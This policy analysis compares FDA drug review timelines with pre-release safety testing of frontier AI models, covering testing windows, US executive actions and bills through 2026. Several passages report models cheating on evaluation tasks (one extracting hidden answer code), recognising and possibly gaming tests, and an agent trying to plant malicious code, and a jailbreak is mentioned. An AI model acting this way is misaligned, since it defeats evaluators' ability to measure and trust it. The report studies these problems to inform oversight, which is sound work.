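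In June 2025, the FDA announced a much faster kind of review. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a company with a voucher should get a decision in one to two months. To qualify, its drug must serve a national priority such as affordability, domestic manufacturing or an unmet medical need. The usual review team examines the application and discusses its recommendation with a panel of senior officials. The legal standards for approval stay the same.

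The one or two months don't include the preparation before the final application, which the FDA expects to take about 60 days. Companies have to send their manufacturing data and proposed label at least that far ahead so reviewers can start on those parts early, according to FDA's *The Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*. When HHS, the health department that oversees the FDA, announced the first nine vouchers, it said the agency also kept the right to take longer if an application was incomplete or there was a manufacturing violation.

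In *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, McGovern (2026) reports that the FDA had awarded vouchers to 22 drugs and approved 12 of them by November 2026, and that the programme had saved eight months or more for several. Some were fairly easy cases, such as a higher dose of the obesity drug Wegovy, but others were harder, including the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss.

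The FDA can sometimes review a drug in less than ten months. If an average application for a drug with a new ingredient takes 7,849 staff hours, twenty people working on nothing else could finish it in about ten weeks. Much of a normal review must therefore be time when reviewers are doing other work or waiting for inspections and answers. With enough specialists, an office reviewing AI models could also finish in weeks, as long as the tests didn't take longer.

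The vouchers are weaker evidence that fast reviews are good. The approvals are too recent for most safety problems to have emerged. Peter Stein, former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. The choice of drugs has also drawn suspicion. CSPI (2026), a consumer advocacy group, pointed out that 10 of the 22 drugs belong to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. A faster review track for AI models would face the same suspicion if officials chose who could use it.

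The programme may already be over. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved it, although HHS says the pilot is continuing. McGovern notes that the agency has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. Career staff are again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme.

### Where the comparison with AI misleads

The FDA's clock starts after the company has finished its trials, which are the slow part. Reviewers check the results and can ask for more data, but they don't run trials themselves. A frontier model reaches an outside reviewer with much less evidence. The developer has its own test results, often from the past few weeks, and outside testers may have to produce much of the remaining evidence after they get access. A 90-day AI review would therefore have to include some of the work that a drug company spends years on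 before it applies.

Drug trials are slow mainly because changes in people's health take time to appear, so AI testing doesn't necessarily need years too. To learn whether a drug still prevents relapse after two years, a company has to follow patients for two years. AI testers can put thousands of questions to copies of a model in an afternoon. But some AI tests also need human participants. To find out whether a model helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work, testers have to recruit beginners and give them time in a laboratory.

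The FDA's standard of evidence would be harder to copy. When a company and the FDA agree on a trial's design in advance, they settle what the trial will measure and what result would count as success, so the reviewer can check the result against those criteria. As Carpenter and Ezell pointed out, AI has no comparable measures of catastrophic harm. Testers are still inventing many of the tests, and two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the same results show that a model is safe to release. Ten months of review instead of ten days wouldn't settle the disagreement unless the reviewers used the time to develop better tests.

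The FDA has authorised more than 1,300 medical devices that use AI, according to Emergo by UL, but these are narrower than general-purpose models. A program that looks for strokes on brain scans, for example, has one stated purpose, and a reviewer can compare its answers with those of doctors. General-purpose models have no defined list of uses to test against.

Pauses in the review clock also make comparisons harder. The FDA's goal for 510(k) reviews is 90 FDA days, but the average wait is 156 calendar days. If an AI law promised a 90-day review but stopped the clock for questions, and developers answered at the speed of device makers, the typical wait would be about five months. OpenAI or Anthropic would normally release two more flagship models in that time. Developers would have good reason to answer faster, but the law should still specify whether the 90 days include pauses.

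### Review time and product life

A year's wait takes up a larger share of a short-lived product's life than of a long-lived one's, so the table below divides review time by product life. The lives used for the drug and the device are rough estimates. For a drug, the table uses 14 years, the most patent life after approval that US law allows when it extends a patent to make up for time lost in trials and review. Many drugs remain in use for decades after that as cheap generics. For a device, the table uses two years, because device makers often say they release an improved version every 18 to 24 months.

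Taking Claude Opus 4.5 as the example, a flagship model is its developer's best for about 70 days and is on sale for about 14 months. Hypothetically, reviewing a model would take either the 90 days in S.5616 or the FDA's eight months for a priority drug.

A result above 100% means that the reviews of a developer's successive flagships would overlap, so the office would need enough staff to review two of them at once. If every model waited 90 days, the public would always be using models at least three months behind the ones that developers had ready. The wait wouldn't in itself shorten a model's time on the market, because its replacement would also arrive 90 days late.

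| Product | Review time | Product life | Review time as a share of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, priority review | 8 months | 14 years under patent | 5% |
| Drug, standard review | 12 months | 14 years under patent | 7% |
| Device, 510(k) | 156 days | 2 years until an improved version | 21% |
| Flagship model, 90-day review | 90 days | 14 months on sale | 21% |
| Flagship model, 90-day review | 90 days | 70 days as the developer's best | 129% |
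| Flagship model, review as long as a priority drug's | 8 months | 14 months on sale | 57% |
| Flagship model, review as long as a priority drug's | 8 months | 70 days as the developer's best | 348% |

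## How long do outside testers get with a model before release?

Outside testers usually get about a week with a frontier model before its release, judging by the testing periods that they and the developers have published. The shortest was three working days and the longest about three weeks. By comparison, the FDA typically takes eight months to review a priority drug.

### Published windows

Four organisations account for most of the published testing periods. UK AISI and CAISI are the British and American government bodies that test frontier models. METR is a research organisation that measures what models can do without human help, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

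Two of the most detailed accounts are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's safety tests, and METR's dated log of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The other rows in the table come from miclchen's list, which quotes system cards and testers' reports. Its dates for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max match those in the original accounts. The working-day counts include every weekday in each window, even public holidays.

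| Model and release | Tester | Published window | Working days | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | Earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11–15 | Not given | miclchen |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | Not given | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sep 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before release | 5 at most | Early checkpoint | miclchen |
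| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | Early checkpoint, then the final one | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | Not given | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 | Not given | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Early checkpoint | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 | Not given | Anthropic |
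| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | Two checkpoints | miclchen |

Outside testers get a median of between five and six working days with a model before release. Some earlier testing periods seem to have been longer. OpenAI gave outside experts access to early versions of GPT-4o about ten weeks before its release in May 2024. But METR had only six days with o1-preview that September, so it isn't clear that testing periods have been getting steadily shorter.

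Testing periods that no tester has published may also be longer. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers, partly using their own survey answers. xAI reported giving an outside tester more than five weeks with Grok 4, and Google reported between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither company named its testers, so it is hard to find out what they did with the time. Google's figure may not describe testing before public release, because the version it gave testers was the May 6, 2025 preview, which it released publicly six weeks before the stable version.

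Some accounts of testing since May 2026 don't show how many days testers had. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't say for how long. Anthropic said that outsiders spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the number of days depends on how many people took part. Fifty people working full time would reach two thousand hours in a week. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements cover evaluations before and after release, but gives no minimum testing period.

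### Access time and working time

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, 20 working days before OpenAI released the model. It shared preliminary results on August 1 and reported that its evaluation took three weeks. A law that guaranteed testers "20 days" would have to specify whether that was the time between first access and release or the time for the evaluation itself.

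The days between the end of testing and the release can be useful, because the developer needs time to act on what testers find. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 on April 9, 2026, about two weeks before the release. UK AISI had much less room with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it received on September 22, 2025, a week before launch. Anthropic itself called this "fairly short notice". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put the time for evaluation at less than a week. (miclchen credits that sentence to "Stein et al.", but it is a footnote in this paper.)

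Testers can also lose some of the time they are given. METR got an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025 and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the November 7 checkpoint was the final one. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14 and published on November 19. Nearly all the results in the report date from after the bug warning, so METR had at most a week to produce them, and only two days before it sent the draft.

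An earlier start would give testers more time, but with a model that the developer is still changing. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6 and found that some did better on chemical and biological tasks and others on hacking or working autonomously. It used the highest score from any checkpoint in its assessment, but an outside tester with one early checkpoint can't do the same. UK AISI tested an early checkpoint and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. An approval authority would need to do at least that kind of follow-up check, but the developer may not settle on a final version until a few days before it wants to launch.

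### What testers can do in a week

A week can be enough to find something important if the tests are ready. During its week with Opus 4.6, CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to set the model hundreds of hacking challenges, and had security experts use it on real tasks. They found several previously unknown software vulnerabilities, which CAISI planned to disclose to the software's maintainers. UK AISI used its three days to check whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage and had time to compare the model with two earlier Claude models, but it didn't test for other ways a misaligned model might cause harm.

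Charnock and colleagues say that testers with one to three weeks can run public benchmarks and do some basic red-teaming (trying to make the model misbehave). Such testing tends to reveal only the obvious problems. Testers usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons.

Running the tests often takes less time than checking the results. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used an automated monitor to check 385 runs for cheating, and it flagged 27. METR's staff read those 27 and decided that the model had cheated in 14. Counting the 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also tried the model with OpenAI's own agent software,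 Codex, but couldn't complete a perfect like-for-like comparison during the assessment.

Seven months later, METR could no longer get a usable result from its tests. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR ignored those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of these numbers reliable. It still concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, but it based this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

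A few more days with GPT-5.6 Sol probably wouldn't have solved this problem. METR would have needed tasks that were harder to do and harder to cheat on, and testers have to build those before the model arrives. In November 2025, METR had very few tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours and was still working on a larger set.

Some tests also take a long time to run. OpenAI notes that testers used to treat models like chatbots, asking a question and judging the answer, whereas current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps. To see what a model does over three days of continuous work, testers have to let it work for three days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the long runs on networked computers that worried Anthropic were hard to test in a short period, and that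 the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, when Anthropic's staff were using the model.

Human-uplift trials, which compare people working with and without a model's help, are also hard to fit into a week if the work takes place in a laboratory. More staff could read more transcripts in that time, but they couldn't make an experiment finish sooner.

Outsiders can save time by checking the developer's tests instead of repeating them, much as FDA reviewers check a company's trials. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. Testing whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking took a lot of computing and staff time, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results and recommend improvements. Even that review took several weeks. This approach also leaves the developer to choose and run the experiments, so reviewers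 would need the power to ask for more.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other signs of misalignment, received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than the 12 days between January 24 and the release.

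In preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found no egregious misalignment. But the model's output often included remarks that it might be in a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo decided it couldn't learn much more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time, and it gave no formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence "for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

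Apollo could have reported only that it had found nothing egregious, which would have reassured many readers. Its refusal is good evidence that the window was too short to judge whether the model was aligned. A short window can still be useful for other purposes, since CAISI found real vulnerabilities with the same model in a week. A model can't fake a working attack, although if it recognises a test it can behave well on purpose or hide a skill by doing badly.

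UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at recognising tests but less likely to mention them. When asked which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. When shown a single test conversation, it recognised it as a test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. But it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0%.

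UK AISI's 2.3% figure also seems inconsistent with Apollo's report of frequent remarks about testing. The two organisations used different scenarios and may have tested different checkpoints, so either result could be a poor predictor of the model's behaviour elsewhere. With more time, they could have investigated the difference.

Time alone may not be enough. To find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, testers can build more realistic scenarios or study the model's internal workings. Anthropic suppressed some of Opus 4.6's internal signals associated with recognising tests, then checked how the model behaved. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need this kind of access too. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could recognise METR's tasks fairly easily. METR looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning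 and found none, but it also relied on OpenAI's assurance that training hadn't pushed the model to hide such reasoning.

Some evidence that would help an authority decide whether to approve a model arrives only after release. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

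### The 20-day norm

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says at least 20 are "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". Twenty business days is four weeks, close to the 30-day window in the voluntary US framework of June 2026.

None of the windows in the table is that long, except possibly GPT-5's, which reaches 20 days only if METR kept its access until release day and the count includes the days after METR shared its preliminary results. UK AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the norm.

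The developers didn't necessarily break the Code. GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini came out before it existed. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a developer that has signed the Code can also skip outside evaluation if it has shown that a new model is as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. AEF-1's figure applies to substantially novel systems, and a developer could argue that Opus 4.6, released 73 days after Opus 4.5, wasn't one. That argument would be harder to make about the autonomous hacking that CAISI tested, since Anthropic reported that all of its own hacking tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6.

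A four-week testing window would fit between releases at the current pace. OpenAI and Anthropic typically release flagship models 70 to 75 days apart, so the window would take up about 40% of the gap. The developer would have to stop changing the model during that time, or testers would again spend part of it on a version the developer wouldn't release.

The norm is still a rule of thumb. It would allow more than enough time to run an existing set of hacking challenges, and probably too little for a laboratory trial with beginners. But *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that shallow outside audits can create a false sense of assurance, which is a good reason to have some minimum. When testers report no problems, readers may not be able to tell whether the testing lasted three days or three months, especially from a press release.

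### Why developers keep windows short

The most obvious reason for short testing periods is the release schedule, since long evaluations can delay a launch. They also require the developer's staff to oversee them. Charnock and colleagues add that developers may be short of people who know how to give outsiders secure access. With deeper access, a tester could leak trade secrets or a way around the model's safeguards. Over four weeks, the model may also change so much that the results no longer apply to the released version.

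The security worries are about how much testers can see, and a developer could reduce them by keeping the model on its own servers and logging what testers do. A stronger objection to a long testing window is that the model keeps changing during it. An approval law would ease the pressure of launch dates, since the developer couldn't release the model until the authority had finished. But it would also give developers a reason to submit a checkpoint as early as possible, before training is finished.

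Developers' own safety teams are short of time too, which makes it less surprising that outsiders got three days. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. It didn't think this had created a significant risk, but it acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation. Anthropic also skipped 3 of the 40 challenges in a standard hacking test, partly because it lacked time.

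Testers can't do much about a short window, because they depend on the developers' goodwill, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions.

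A developer can also give a tester no time at all. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first, the Financial Times reported. It was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that similar US organisations did get access.

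Anthropic hasn't explained the decision. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, it had paused some outside hacking tests after an incident at UK AISI in which one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Whether the pause affected Mythos 5.1 is unclear. British testing was voluntary, so UK AISI had no legal right to insist on it. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended that arrangement in August but declined to rule out a law.

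## How did US pre-release review work in 2026, and what would Congress require?

US government testers have no legal right to see a model before its release. Even so, in June 2026 the government imposed restrictions that led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after launching them. It then persuaded OpenAI to withhold another model family from the general public for 13 days. The government had not published a standard for either decision.

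### From agreements to an executive order

CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, first made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service (2026) pointed out that these agreements didn't provide for informing the public about the tests and didn't cover some frontier developers. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

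By then the White House was planning a more formal process. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, traces the plan to April, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its first Mythos model. A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days with a model before release, although IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes this as voluntary. President Trump was due to sign a draft on May 21 but cancelled the ceremony. Officials still disagreed about how restrictive and compulsory the programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

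Trump signed a milder version on June 2, this time in private, as *Trump signs scaled-back AI executive order setting 30-day voluntary safety review* reported. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified test of how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of the government's electronic spying, would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

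- ask the government whether a model it was developing was covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

Under the order, the government's 30 days of access come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, and the public would have to wait until those partners had had their turn as well. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* instead describes the 30 days as coming before any wider release. The 30 days are a maximum, so the government could take two days over a model and still be within the order.

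The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the order sets no deadlines for the government's replies. A developer that asks whether its model is covered could wait a week or two months for an answer. The developer also has little chance of challenging the answer, because the test is classified and officials will share results only "as appropriate".

The order does not penalise developers that decline to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that such developers might still lose out on government contracts or early access to other companies' models.

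The order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, but it doesn't mention export controls, which the Commerce Department can already use to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Wilson Sonsini observed that a model the government has designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for export controls. A developer that volunteered its model for the test might therefore help the government make a case for restricting it. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic.

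### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched the two models on June 9. According to Londoño's article for the Cato Institute, the company said it had tested them with government officials and received assurances that they were safe. Amazon then flagged a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut both models down for everyone.

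Commerce made the decision, but what evidence it had is much less clear. Londoño writes that the government justified the controls with verbal evidence, and that nobody reported an expert evaluation supporting them. The public learned about the jailbreak from the press.

Government and industry also had no agreed scale for judging when a jailbreak is severe enough to act on. A person familiar with the case told Axios, for *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, that such a scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. A technique that gets one forbidden answer out of a model is less worrying than one that defeats all its safeguards. If Amazon's jailbreak was the narrower kind, Commerce could have been right to worry even if the outside testers who found no universal jailbreak before the launch were correct.

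Anthropic negotiated privately with the government for about two and a half weeks. It added cybersecurity safeguards, and Commerce lifted the controls in late June, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026). The models returned on July 1 after 19 days offline. Without a published standard, outsiders couldn't tell whether the new safeguards solved the problem or were just what the two sides could agree on.

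An approval requirement might not have prevented any of this. Government testers had already examined both models and, according to Anthropic, were satisfied, so they would probably have approved them if approval had been required. The government would still have needed the power to act after release and a quicker way to settle what the developer had to fix.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing the White House what GPT-5.6 could do since before Anthropic's shutdown. Shortly before the planned launch, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked a US AI company to restrict a model before launch. Altman also spoke to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of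 the government had tested and approved the model.

The stated reason was that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, in the words of Axios' source, and that the administration wanted adequate safeguards on models that capable. Neither phrase sets a clear standard for developers. OpenAI could compare its model with Mythos on hacking tests, but it couldn't know in advance which safeguards officials would consider adequate.

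On June 26, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations. It said it was doing so at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Press reports described a stronger role for the government, that of approving the partners.

CAISI ran further tests over the next week and a half. According to Axios' *Scoop* on the end of the restrictions, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. Altman also held talks with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that it would release all three sizes of GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, and it did.

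On the day of the public launch, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks. Smillie reported that he didn't describe any of them. They could have been new safeguards, changes to the models or different rules about who could use them. If reviewers found faults and OpenAI fixed them, that would be one of the best arguments for pre-release review, but Altman's statement doesn't show whether this happened.

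The public launch came 13 days after the preview, about a sixth of OpenAI's typical gap between flagships. The review took longer than 13 days, because officials had been looking at the model before June 26. About 20 organisations had the model from the first day, so they did not have to wait for the public launch.

The review also took a lot of senior officials' time. Two cabinet secretaries, two White House offices and CAISI worked on a single launch. Altman expected the next review to go "much smoother", which is plausible for a second attempt. But an authority that had to approve a flagship model every three weeks could not rely on the treasury secretary to take part in each review.

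### The August framework

The executive order required the framework by August 1. The administration finished it in early August and chose not to publish it. People briefed at the White House described it to Axios for its *Scoop* article.

It defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. According to these sources, it doesn't clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The definition would probably exclude many companies with less advanced models. Various officials, rather than a single office, would carry out each review, which would continue June's improvised arrangement in a more orderly form.

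During the 30 days of government access, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. If those limits apply to the developer's own staff, the review would not only delay the launch but also hinder the developer's research and programming, because developers use new models for this work before releasing them.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. This should make the results more likely to apply to the released model, but companies must then hold back a nearly finished model during the review.

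The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is a strange gap in a system designed to catch dangerous models before release, because a developer can't withdraw an open model once it is out, as it could a closed one. A developer could avoid review by publishing its model's weights, although few companies would give away their most valuable product to save 30 days.

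Five Democratic senators complained on August 4 about unpredictable reviews and opaque standards, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. The Congressional Research Service had already listed some ways a voluntary review could miss dangerous models. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem.

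### The autumn flagships

From September to November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI released seven flagship models, about one every two weeks. The government's review framework is secret, and there is little public information about how it reviewed these models or how long the reviews took.

The release dates show no sign of long delays. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 56 days after GPT-5.6 became public, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after that. The gaps between Anthropic's releases were 84 and 69 days, which is normal for the company. None of these launches is known to have involved a public stand-off like the one over GPT-5.6.

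The reviews may have been quick, or they may have run alongside the developers' own testing. Some of the models may not have counted as covered. At least some American testing took place, since US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

If the government had used its full 30 days for each model, it would have been reviewing three at once from October 18 to November 9. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. The overlap is calculated by counting back 30 days from each release. If the 30 days came before a partner preview, as the order describes, the reviews would have started even earlier.

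A model could pass this kind of review and still be worrying for other reasons. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models and that some OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned" about it. The order's classified test covers hacking ability, so even a perfect accuracy score on it would not show whether people could still follow what the model was doing.

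By December the administration was also turning to private reviewers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Was this approval in all but name?

When Axios wrote in July that OpenAI had a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official objected. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and companies alone decide when to release a model and to whom. The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to wait and the June order rules out a licence based on its own framework. But the statement is harder to reconcile with reports that Lutnick wanted to know that every relevant part of the government had approved the model.

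OpenAI went along with the request but didn't want it to become normal. In a memo to employees, Altman wrote that the company had told the government "this is not our preferred long term model". He was more positive after the launch, when he called the process productive and said government testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick". The memo is probably the better guide to what OpenAI thought, because by July Altman was speaking on television about officials whose goodwill he would need again within a few months.

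The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute, which rarely agree about regulation, both concluded that the government was now licensing frontier models.

Commerce restricted Anthropic's models on June 12, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit its own launch. The Center for American Progress argues from this sequence that the restriction threatened every other developer, which made the framework voluntary "in name only". It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Defense Department dispute, and when the standard is secret, outsiders can't tell a security decision from a grudge. The Center adds that an administration could secretly give a new model to one political party before an election and withhold it from the other.

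Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval for AI but thinks the informal version is in some ways worse. An agency created by Congress must follow a known procedure, base its decisions on specific risks, and publish its reasons, and the company can appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections and had to negotiate in private.

In the Fable case, Anthropic was restricted even though it had let the government test its models. Londoño takes the case as proof that companies which refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, but that claim goes further than the evidence. The case is better evidence that taking part gives a developer no protection.

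The government had a power to block and used it once. It then made a request that OpenAI had good reason to take seriously. This falls short of an approval requirement, though a company deciding whether to launch next week may see little difference. The clearest test of whether approval was required would be a developer refusing such a request and launching anyway, which OpenAI did not do.

The two organisations also want similar things from Congress, and neither asks for the government to approve every model. Londoño asks for clear rules that apply only to significant risks, with limits on what regulators can do. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

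### What Congress would require

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed two bills. The first was part of a package he announced on July 21. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, called the package's testing proposal the first federal mandate for pre-release access to frontier models.

PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises the bill of that name, S.5061, which would require developers to register their frontier models and give the NSA the weights, with details of how to run them, at least 21 days before putting a model on the market. A developer that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. A leading developer could afford a year of fines at the minimum rate, $36.5 million, so the penalty would be a serious deterrent only if officials set it well above the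 minimum.

With a model's weights, rather than just access to it, the NSA could run the model on its own computers and study its internal workings without relying on the developer. It would also hold a very valuable file that attackers would want to steal. The Congressional Research Service warned that even under the voluntary order, government systems holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

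Warner wrote his second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, with Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, and they introduced it on September 24. The bill would require companies to test new models for safety and security before release and would give the government access 45 days before release, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026).

On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Warner had expected the objection, which did not defeat the bill itself. The Senate has never voted on the bill's merits.

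Other senators were negotiating a broader bill at the same time. Their September draft would have let the government block unsafe models and placed a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also have overridden state AI laws.

Of the three serious frontier AI proposals in Congress, the MONITOR Act goes furthest. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on December 3 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until a new regulator in the Commerce Department approved it. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to test AI, would do the testing. The other two proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models.

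Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would also require developers to wait for a decision before launching a model, whereas in the summer of 2026 they could legally launch if officials said nothing. The Act's effect would then depend heavily on how long the regulator had to decide and what happened if it missed the deadline. In that case, the 2024 Senate bill S.5616 would have let the developer launch.

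Mandatory testing without a veto has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model but give it no power to block one. Developers could launch if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on CAISI keeping up with every release. In July, CAISI's annual operating budget was $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million for the work that Trump's AI plan had already given it, Axios reported.

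The table compares the main proposals with the order now in force.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Time before release | Power over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order of May 2026 | Never signed | 90 days | None; voluntary |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Up to 30 days, before trusted partners get the model | None in the order |
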